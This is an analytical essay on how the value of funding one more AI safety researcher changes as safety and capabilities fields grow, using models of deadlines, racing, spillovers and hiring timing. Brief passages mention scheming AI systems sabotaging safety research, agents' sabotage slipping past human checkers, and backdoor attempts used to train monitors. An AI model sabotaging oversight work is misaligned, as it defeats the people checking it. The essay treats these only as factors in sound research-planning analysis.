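Staff's share of research spending has probably fallen since then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If, for illustration, half of that went to research, staff would have to cost $12.5 billion a year to make up a third of the research budget. That would be over $4 million for each of the roughly 3,000 people who worked at OpenAI in 2025, including those who don't do research.

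Even a third is too high for ε. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so the share has to be multiplied by λ. Models also improve because companies train them on more compute, which extra researchers don't supply. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in models' time horizon, with a range of 31 to 71 percent. (A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.) Multiplying the share, λ and the software percentage gives a rough ε.

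| What doubles | ε if λ = 0.5 | ε if λ = 1 | Cut in the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 5 to 10% |
| Researchers and research compute | 0.23 | 0.46 | 15 to 27% |

Gan finds that halving research compute delays an 18-month path by about four months. This implies an elasticity of about 0.3 for compute alone, roughly in line with the other estimates. None of these values is close to the 1 that would justify the plain ratio. Doubling the chips makes about twice as much difference as doubling the people, so the funder has another reason to check which of the two has doubled.

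### Whether researchers or experiments are the bottleneck

The main attempt to measure how well compute substitutes for researchers produced two incompatible estimates. Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Tadepalli reports that they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, but at −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of frontier models instead.

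The disagreement is about whether experiments on small models are a good guide to large ones. If they are, a company with four times the compute can run four times as many useful experiments, and plentiful compute can make up for scarce researchers. If only experiments near the frontier are informative, each one needs more compute as the frontier advances, and the company may not be able to run any more of them than before. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of training runs.

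The often-used value of 0.61 doesn't settle this. Tadepalli takes it from the GATE model of AI automation and uses it for something different, how well AI labour substitutes for human labour across research tasks. That model includes compute for running automated researchers but not for experiments. Tadepalli says that no estimate of this elasticity exists. Other models use 0.5 or 0.67, and all of them draw on studies of machinery and workers in the wider economy, which are a weak guide to an AI company.

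The value of σ would also determine how ε changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If both rates continue for three years and σ is 0.61, researchers become the scarce input, and 1 percent more of them raises research output by 0.59 percent, up from 0.33 percent. If σ is instead 2.58, the effect falls to 0.15 percent. So people who think researchers will soon become the bottleneck have a reason to worry more about capabilities hiring in 2029 than in 2026, while people who think compute can replace researchers have a reason to worry less.

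Putting a single C into any of these formulas raises a more basic problem. Tadepalli points out that the usual model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people believe this. If a small number of researchers produce most of the progress, an average hire brings the deadline forward by less than we would calculate from ε, and an exceptional hire brings it forward by much more.

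### Labour that headcounts miss

Since 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of the labour in AI research, but headcounts don't include them. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026). Popular AI stresses that this measures how long the agents run, not what they discover.

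OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided more informative figures in November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, as much as a well-paid colleague would cost. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

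How this changes ε depends on whether agents multiply human researchers' output or add to it. If each researcher gets four times as much done with agents but still has to direct them, 1 percent more researchers still means 1 percent more research labour. The deadline is closer because everyone works faster, but ε is unchanged. If agents work alone, with 3.1 agent days for each human day, and an agent day were as productive as a human one, people would supply only 24 percent of the labour, and ε for human hiring would fall to about a quarter of its former value.

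Tadepalli's model allows for both possibilities. In it, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. However much AI labour there is, L researchers can't produce more than L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). At a σ of 0.61, unlimited agents able to do half the tasks would raise research output at most 5.9-fold, and agents able to do 90 percent would raise it up to 366-fold. At a σ of zero, the limits are 2-fold and 10-fold. Close to the limit, output is proportional to the number of people, because the tasks they do are the ones that limit output. Each human researcher then matters a lot for the speed of progress, even though agents do most of the work.

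People still seem to do the tasks that limit the pace of AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from the rest of research.

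Newer models help considerably when a person is in charge. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues had asked for this kind of experiment two months earlier, though a single task scored by how fast the script runs is probably close to the best case for AI.

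Better models could in turn speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the recent gain is about 9 percent per point, by spreading a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulated cases, but warns against reading that as a probability.

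Much of the information that would settle this question is secret or unmeasured. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets spent on running AI agents, although OpenAI had said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders with better access can't always share what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

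### Which field AI will speed up first

Safety researchers use agents too, so AI can raise their output as well as bring the deadline forward. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive, and ε is 0.15. If only capabilities researchers benefit, the time left and the total safety labour both fall by 19 percent. If both fields benefit equally, safety researchers do 3.2 times as much work before the deadline as they would without AI. Which field speeds up first could therefore matter more than how many people either field hires.

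The most detailed forecast of that order estimated when AI would make research in each of ten areas ten times faster than it is today. Five are in safety: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), AI control (preventing damage by models that may be hostile) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The other five are pre-training algorithms, post-training, data generation, the scaffolding that lets models act as agents, and the efficiency of training and running models.

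The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average. The forecaster gave the most weight to how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how far progress depends on labour instead of compute. The need for insight came next, followed by task length, companies' incentives, the risk that scheming AIs sabotage the work, and the amount of available training data. The scores combine ratings from three language models with the forecaster's judgement after a week of skimming papers and AI-written summaries.

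Capabilities research scored higher on average than safety research, at 6.45 against 5.21. Agent scaffolding scored highest at 7.35 and alignment theory lowest at 4.04. The exception to the pattern was pre-training algorithms, which scored 5.37 because they need so much compute, below AI control, dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability.

The result looks less secure when broken down by factor than the averages suggest. Clearer feedback puts capabilities ahead by 1.18 points, but heavier dependence on compute sets it back by 1.05, so the two largest factors nearly cancel. The remaining lead comes mostly from smaller factors such as insight, scheming and incentives. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink the lead from 1.24 to about 0.15. The dispute over experiments therefore matters here too, because if experiments are the bottleneck, cheap AI labour does less for capabilities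 research and more for safety research, which needs fewer chips.

A commenter who works in the field disagreed with the forecast on other grounds. They argued that capabilities research will slow down once models can do week-long tasks, because the obvious way to test whether a new model is better will be to give it tasks of that length. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. The commenter accepted that efficiency work and pre-training avoid this problem, since researchers there can hold the model's ability fixed or use a measure of prediction error that is quick to compute. Another reader observed that some safety work benefits from large amounts of mediocre output. For example, many clumsy attempts to insert a back door are useful for training a monitor, whereas mediocre ideas about pre-training are mostly a nuisance.

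*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports the emphasis on feedback. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour on one chip, and kept whatever improved the scores on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

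This is a better result than the agents in Owen and Bye's test achieved in capabilities research, but the two tests set very different standards, since one compares agents with people who had a day at most and the other with a published innovation. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they say that scalable oversight and finding out what a model really knows are much harder to supervise. In those areas an agent's mistakes or sabotage could get past the people checking its work. AI seems likely to speed up part of safety research about as early as it speeds up capabilities research, but to speed up the part that worries people most a good deal later.

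### What the order means for hiring now

In one of the forecast's scenarios, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would advance as far as it would in twenty years at today's pace. If dangerous systems arrive during that time, humans will have done nearly all the safety work completed by then, and people hired before 2030 will have done most of it.

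If automated safety research arrives in time, an ordinary hire adds much less. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, one more researcher in a field of 1,000 added about 0.014 percentage points to P. Suppose the field works for three years, and agents contribute the equivalent of another 27,000 researcher-years before the deadline. She then adds only a tenth as much. Her work is just as good, but it is now a much smaller part of the total. (All the quantities are invented.)

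A person hired now is therefore worth most to the funder in the scenario where safety is going worst. Hiring can still matter a lot in the better scenario, but the funder would need to hire different people. Someone who made the automated research 1 percent more productive would add 270 researcher-years, as much as 90 ordinary hires. To raise that productivity, the forecaster suggests building benchmarks for problems that have none, creating models with known flaws for agents to practise on, and writing research proposals detailed enough for an agent to carry out. Companies could help by reserving each new model for safety research during its first month.

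Such a hire is useful only if agents become good enough in time and their results can be trusted, while direct work on today's problems is most useful if either condition fails. A funder who can't tell which will happen has reason to fund both, starting with the work that takes longest, since a benchmark for scalable oversight will be of little use if it is ready a year after the agents are.

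## Allowing for spillovers, displacement and rivals' responses

A benchmark for scalable oversight can also help a company that only wants a better product, because customers pay more for a model whose work they can check. The valuation so far leaves out such side effects. It also assumes that each new safety researcher would otherwise have done nothing relevant, and that AI companies don't change what they do in response to her findings.

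### When safety research improves products

The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which people worried about misaligned AI helped develop. OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. According to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) performed as well as one with 175 billion. A model that much smaller is far cheaper to run. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch.

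The comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of the work by someone who did it, include a long argument about whether the safety benefit was worth this. One commenter thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of this effect to RLHF. The post's author replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The author added that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of the commenter's own guess at AI investment in 2023, enough to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by a week or two. The author estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra investment did three to five times as much harm as typical AI investment because more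 of it went directly towards AGI.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, behaved so erratically that the commenter called it economically unviable. Others, however, attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat window. The Bing example suggests that RLHF was hard to replace in early 2023, but it is little help in estimating how many weeks of progress depended on RLHF.

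If a safety field of 1,100 people loses those one to four weeks before the deadline, it loses 21 to 85 researcher-years of work. Applying the commenter's multiplier to the author's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks, or roughly 60 to 210 researcher-years. Over five years the same field does 5,500 researcher-years of work, so RLHF would have to make that work about 4 percent more productive to offset the largest of these losses. That seems achievable for a method that so much later alignment research built on, though nobody has measured the gain.

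This arithmetic fails if more people can't make up for lost time. Some critics of dual-purpose research imagine a case in which alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can happen in parallel, and the other 100 consist of four lines of thought that each take 25 consecutive years. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish those four, even if the work that sped it up also completes all 900 of the parallel years. People who expect safety to depend on slow theoretical progress therefore have good reason to reject a trade that looks favourable in researcher-years.

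RLHF is also an unusually large spillover. In the deadline model, a safety researcher would have to speed up capabilities as much as C/(εS) average capabilities researchers to cancel her own contribution. With 50 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, that is about 333 if the deadline elasticity (ε) is 0.15, or 50 if ε is 1. Few people do that by accident, so the funder can mostly ignore spillovers from ordinary projects but should closely examine the rare one that might change how every company trains its models.

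Some people would object that the problem is much more general. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time to advanced AI. Interpretability, for instance, helps developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* makes much the same observation but welcomes it, because companies will willingly adopt alignment techniques that give them a competitive edge. Both effects can occur together. But if a technique helps sell products, a company would probably have developed it anyway, so the safety researcher who developed it did less harm and deserves less credit.

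### When better models help safety research

Capabilities research gives safety researchers better models to study and better tools. Nobody could have run Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated alignment researchers on the models of 2022. Similarly, a defender of RLHF conceded that most follow-up methods hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later, which suggests that some safety research was done too early.

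An extra capabilities researcher mostly changes when these gains arrive. Suppose a model good enough to help with safety research arrives in three years and a dangerous one in five, which gives safety researchers two years with the helpful model. If all capability progress becomes 10 percent faster, the dates move to 2.7 and 4.5 years, so safety researchers get the helpful model sooner but have only 1.8 years to use it before the dangerous one arrives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing shortens the period in which AI systems at each level of capability can contribute labour to safety.

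The spillover is positive when a capabilities project brings the helpful model forward more than the dangerous one. Making existing models cheaper to run might do this, if safety researchers use the savings and developers don't put them into training. Another possible exception is an overhang, in which holding back a technique leads to a sudden jump in capabilities when someone uses it later. The defence of RLHF relies partly on this argument, which is plausible for a method that any company could copy within months but weaker for one that would otherwise have taken years to find.

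### What the researcher would otherwise have done

A funder might expect to do twice as much good by hiring someone away from a capabilities team, since one field gains a person and the other loses one. The effect is much smaller. Adding a safety researcher raises S/C by a fraction 1/S, but removing a capabilities researcher raises it by only about 1/C. In any model where only S/C matters, a move from capabilities to safety is therefore worth

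(1/S + 1/C) ÷ (1/S) = 1 + S/C

times as much as adding a newcomer. With one safety researcher for every fifty capabilities researchers, the gain from shrinking the larger field is only 2 percent. If capabilities researchers matter only through the deadline, the multiplier is 1 + εS/C, and with an ε of 0.15 the gain falls to 0.3 percent.

It matters far more whether the new researcher would have worked on safety anyway. If there is a 60 percent chance that another safety organisation would have hired her for equally useful work, and it would leave the post empty without her, the funder adds only 0.4 of a researcher on average. If the other organisation hires its next choice, the field still gains one researcher, but perhaps a less able one. There seem to be no good data on what people who enter AI safety would otherwise do, but the funder can at least ask applicants about their other offers.

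The formula treats capabilities researchers as interchangeable, which makes it a poor guide to exceptional people. Someone who does as much for capabilities as 25 average researchers is worth 1 + 25/50, or 1.5 times as much as a newcomer, if she is an average safety researcher after the move. For someone whose absence would delay a lab, it is better to estimate the delay directly. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and there are 1,000 safety researchers. Her own safety work until then adds five researcher-years. If her departure also delays dangerous AI by a week, the other researchers gain 19 researcher-years between them, almost four times as much. A delay of two days would be enough to match her own work. By comparison, removing an average member of a capabilities field of 10,000 people, with ε at 0.15, delays the deadline by about 40 minutes. (All these quantities are illustrations.)

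Few people can delay the whole frontier by a week, because a lab can replace them and its rivals keep working. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubts that RLHF depended on any particular safety researcher, since the team its author believed had built ChatGPT would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Losing a researcher may not move the deadline at all if the lab is behind its rivals. If the lab is ahead, the delay stops mattering once a rival overtakes it.

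*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivals might react to a large slowdown at one lab. Three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The baseline assumes, for illustration, that each lab puts half its compute into capabilities research, the race takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. When one lab cuts its research compute almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their total compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6 percent. In this baseline, the rivals don't react to a very small slowdown, such as one departure might cause.

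### How companies divide their resources between safety and speed

Companies also decide how much safety research to do themselves, so an event that changes C may change S too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice for firms that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. A disaster, which becomes less likely as firms spend more on safety, costs every firm something and wipes out the prize. Their production functions are

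performance = q_p × M_p^f

safety = q_s × M_s^g ÷ performance^t

M_p and M_s are the compute that the firm uses for performance and safety, and q_p and q_s measure how productive that compute is. Safety here means the odds that the firm avoids a disaster. The exponents f and g measure how much additional compute helps, and t measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. (In the paper, f, g and t are β, α and θ.)

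Substituting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to M_s^g ÷ M_p^(tf). If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(g − tf). With f and g both at 0.5 and t at 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 7.6 to 1. With t at 0.5, they rise to 10.7 to 1. The share of compute that goes to safety stays the same in both cases, so keeping that share fixed keeps safety constant only if g equals tf. This matches the condition that a equals b in the hazard equation.

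Cheaper compute lets identical firms buy more of both inputs. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute lowers safety if t is greater than g/f and raises it if t is smaller. This holds whether every firm can cause a disaster or only the winner can. They found no formula for the firms' choices, so they calculated them numerically for many parameter values. The pattern is robust across those values but unproved. They also have little evidence that safety improves predictably with compute, so g, and therefore the direction of the effect, is uncertain.

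Helping only one firm can backfire too. With a large enough discount on compute, one firm can outcompete the rest while still being careful, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. A smaller discount may leave its rivals close enough to respond by taking less care over safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a firm only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduces safety. Someone who joins the capabilities team of a slightly more careful lab, hoping to help the better side win, should take this result seriously.

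The number of firms matters as well as their size. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed rather than safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), explains that firms in a crowded market race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it had stayed out, so it may as well try to win.

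The number of firms also determines whether giving all of them more resources raises or lowers the risk. When there are few firms, each stands to gain enough from AGI to have a reason to avoid catastrophe, and more resources can improve safety even though they also make AGI arrive sooner. When there are many, the same resources make catastrophe more likely. A government that limits compute could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. UChicago Harris reports that the economists favour limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

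Gan also finds that adding labs increases the danger, although in his model each new lab brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. At his baseline settings, two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capabilities research, three put in 50 percent and four put in the maximum of 95 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. However, the labs can't choose their safety spending, so the model can't show whether richer firms would become more careful.

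A funder who learns that C has doubled should therefore ask whether existing companies grew or new ones entered. If there are only a few companies and they grew, their own safety teams may have grown too. If new companies entered, each company may be devoting a smaller share of its resources to safety than before.

### Whether companies offset outside safety work

Suppose a company wants 100 researcher-years of work on monitoring its models, and a funder supports outside researchers who publish 20 researcher-years of work the company can use. The company might hire for the remaining 80 and move the other 20 to product development. Total safety work would then be unchanged, and the funder would in effect have paid for 20 researcher-years of capabilities work. Crowding out is complete in this way if the company aims for a fixed amount of safety. If it instead sets a fixed budget for safety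 and spends it well, useful outside research adds to the total.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives reasons to expect some companies to behave in the second way. For example, a company may make concessions to worried staff up to a certain cost, so cheaper safety techniques would provide more protection. A careful developer under competitive pressure might even spend more on safety after its capabilities improve, because it can better afford to, though this effect weakens as the improvements spread to rivals. When the pressure comes from regulators or the public, a company has reason to choose whatever satisfies them, so it may not use the most effective technique.

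Even a company that doesn't reduce its safety team can respond to safer technology by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In a simple model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is P = e^(−Y/S), where Y is the level of capability that a company deploys and S is the amount of outside safety work. The company chooses Y to maximise P × (Y + v), where v is the value it places on the world without its system. The best choice is Y = S − v, or zero if S is less than v. The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that v is 1.

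| Outside safety work (S) | P if capability stays at 3 | P if the company chooses, up to a limit of 3 | P if the company chooses without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 69% | 69% | 42% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | 38% |

More safety work initially makes catastrophe more likely, because it leads a cautious company to deploy something dangerous. It reduces the risk once the company is already deploying as much capability as it can. If v is zero and there is no limit on how much the company can deploy, P is always 37 percent, so an extra safety researcher has no effect, even though she would be most valuable at that same P in the hazard form with C held fixed.

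Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a similar result for competing firms. When every company learns of a safety breakthrough, they can cancel out its entire benefit by taking greater risks to get ahead, but not if they have already reached the highest performance they can afford. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, since they have little caution left to give up. If today's developers are building as fast as they can, added risk-taking should offset little of the benefit now, and more if they later begin to hold back for safety reasons.

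In Gan's calibration, faster racing offsets part of the benefit of better safety research. A 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept spending the same share of compute on research. Instead, they raise that share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Nobody has measured the offset at real AI companies. Deducting about 30 percent from the value of an outside safety researcher seems a reasonable starting point, but the deduction should be larger for research that mainly makes a hesitant company confident enough to release its model.

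Companies may also respond differently from one another. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, only cautious labs will adopt costly safeguards, so a more reckless lab will take the lead. Its author acknowledges that the weakest premise may be that caution slows a lab down. That premise is false for RLHF, which improved the product. It is more plausible for a test that delays a release by two months, so the value of developing such a test depends partly on whether anyone will make every company use it.

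### Why companies undersupply shared safety knowledge

Crowding out is less of a concern for research that no company would have funded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists underinvestment in safety research as a market failure in frontier AI, and attributes it to large upfront costs and spillovers. A company that pays for a safety result bears the whole cost, but its rivals can use the result for free once it is published, and publishing gives the company no lead over them.

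Suppose a way to detect deceptive models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $6 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $30 million, not counting any benefit to the public. But a company gets most of the benefit from a filter designed for its own chatbot, so it will probably pay for that itself. Other things equal, the funder should prefer openly published work that applies to many companies' models, including theory that may not be useful for years.

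How C grows also affects this choice. If C doubles because five more developers of the same size enter, each would still save only $6 million, so none would pay for the method, but it would now be worth $60 million to all ten together. An outside researcher who develops it would then do more good than before. Suppose instead that C doubles because the original five double in size, and each would now save $12 million. Any one of them would have reason to develop the method itself, and the outside researcher may only get it finished a little sooner.

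## Calculating the value of one more researcher as both fields grow

Suppose the funder has found someone who would do this kind of openly published work. To calculate what she adds, take S = 600, C = 30,000 and P = 0.5. The 600 is the 2025 count of technical safety staff and the other two numbers are invented, so all the results are illustrations and not estimates of risk. The contest form, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, links the three once it has an exponent for diminishing returns:

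P = S^m/(S^m + kC^m)

The exponent m stands for everything that makes returns diminish, such as duplicated work and running out of easy problems. Doubling S doubles the odds of success if m is 1, but raises them by only 15 percent if m is 0.2. The constant k is set so that P equals 0.5 at the start.

One more researcher raises S by a fraction 1/S, which raises the odds by m/S. A small proportional rise in the odds raises P by P(1 − P) times as much, so the marginal value is

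mP(1 − P)/S

That is 0.042 percentage points if m is 1, and 0.0083 if m is 0.2. The funder would have to pay for about 24 researchers to raise P by one point in the first case, and about 120 in the second.

The table shows what happens to this value when one or both fields double.

| Starting P | m | Value of the next researcher (points) | S doubles | C doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
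| 0.1 | 1 | 0.015 | −17% | −45% | −50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.042 | −56% | −11% | −50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.015 | −72% | +65% | −50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.003 | −44% | −11% | −50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0083 | −50% | −0.5% | −50% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.003 | −55% | +12% | −50% |

The last column is the same in every row. If both fields double, the ratio stays at 1 to 50 and P doesn't change, but each additional safety researcher raises P by half as much. Raising P by one point then takes 48 more safety researchers instead of 24. So someone who knows only that the ratio hasn't changed can't tell whether the next hire would add 0.042 points or 0.021.

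The size of the safety field (S) usually affects the marginal value of a safety researcher more than the size of the capabilities field (C) does. For small changes, 1 percent more capabilities researchers changes that value by −m(1 − 2P) percent, and 1 percent more safety researchers changes it by m(1 − 2P) − 1 percent. S therefore has the larger effect whenever m(1 − 2P) is below one half. This holds at any P if m is 0.5 or less, but only when P is above 0.25 if m is 1. A funder who thinks that safety is probably failing and that returns barely diminish is right to watch C more closely than S, although in that case a rise in C lowers the value of the next safety hire.

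### When the two fields have different returns

The two fields need not have the same exponent. If capabilities has its own exponent, n, so that the odds are S^m/(kC^n), the marginal value is still mP(1 − P)/S, and n affects it only through P. Suppose m is 0.4 and n is 0.8. When both fields double, P falls from 0.50 to 0.43 and the value of the next researcher falls by 51 percent, almost the same as with equal exponents. The fall is 60 percent if P starts at 0.1 and 38 percent if it starts at 0.9. With the exponents swapped, P rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and the fall is 38 percent if P starts at 0.1 and 60 percent if it starts at 0.9.

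Unequal exponents matter more for someone trying to hold P steady. With m at 0.4 and n at 0.8, the number of safety researchers has to quadruple each time the number of capabilities researchers doubles, and the next safety researcher is then worth 75 percent less. If capabilities researchers matter only because they bring the deadline forward, n is m times the deadline elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.15, the high end of the rough estimates for researchers alone, 11 percent more safety researchers would offset a doubling of C, and the next one would be worth only 10 percent less.

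### Hiring now or later

If S grows by 21 percent a year and P stays the same, a place that the funder adds a year from now will be worth 17 percent less than one added today, and a place added in five years will be worth 61 percent less. If C also grows by 35 percent a year, which is a rough guess, and m is 1, P will fall over time. A place added in five years will then be worth 76 percent less than one added today if P starts at 0.1, 64 percent less if it starts at 0.5, and 42 percent less if it starts at 0.9.

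A good objection to this is that a researcher who starts early takes the easy problems and leaves harder ones for later researchers. If P depends on all the work done by the deadline, a researcher-year in 2026 adds the same to the total as one in 2031, so the field's growth is no reason to hurry. I think this is right but incomplete, for two reasons. First, researchers working in the same year duplicate some of each other's work. If the duplication exponent (λ) is 0.5, a year of work in the larger field is worth 9 percent less after one year and 38 percent less after five. Second, early work can attract later work. If every 1 percent added to the field's accumulated research keeps that total 1 percent higher from then on, the full 17 percent applies.

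Cotton-Barratt also modelled this second possibility. In his first model, work had no effect on later work, and effort aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as effort aimed at late AI. When work led to more work, effort aimed at late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as effort aimed at early AI. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between. But his colleagues' guesses varied enormously. Combining the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

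The philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find out that it was the wrong kind, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

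At 21 percent growth, the field becomes ten times as large in about twelve years, so under the full 17 percent rule, growth would take that long to cancel a tenfold gain from better aim. Over five years, waiting is better only if a researcher will then be more than 2.6 times as useful. Under the 9 percent rule, she needs to be only 1.6 times as useful. That isn't much to expect for work that depends on the details of future models, but it seems hard to achieve for work on a problem that already exists in deployed systems, such as detecting sabotage by coding agents.

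Ord also described kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Course setting, which means working out what direction a field should take, helps for longer if it happens sooner. So does self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better. Growth compounds, and he guessed that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours of labour later. If the field is ten times as large by then, those hours are worth ten of today's hours under the 17 percent rule, still more than an hour of almost any research achieves. He was least sure about serial depth, the need for some stages of research to finish before others begin. Serial depth is a reason to start early, but his examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

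He advised favouring this preparatory work for about a decade and doing more of the specific research afterwards. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. That decade has now passed, so by his argument the balance should have shifted somewhat towards direct work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for AI able to transform the world is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He now says that direct work on safety and governance gets an extra multiplier because the field is more neglected today than it will be later, and that in some cases this outweighs the risk of a slow project finishing too late.

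He still thinks people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training promising students. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, a five-year project keeps about 80 percent of its value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting early dates, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If he is right, the same project is more likely than not to finish too late.

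These dates matter a great deal for anyone deciding whether to train others. Imagine a researcher who could spend this year on her own work or on training one person who would otherwise never enter the field. The trainee starts in two years and stays for five. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that newcomers are 0.3 times as productive as the average researcher in their first two years, 0.7 times in the next two and 0.8 times after that. Using those numbers, the 17 percent rule and an 80 percent chance that the work comes in time, the trainee's five years are worth almost exactly one year of an average researcher's work today. Training two people at once would be clearly better than doing research. But if dangerous AI arrives in four years, each trainee is worth only about 0.4 of a year, and the researcher should probably get on with her own work.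 (The length of stay and the delay are invented.)

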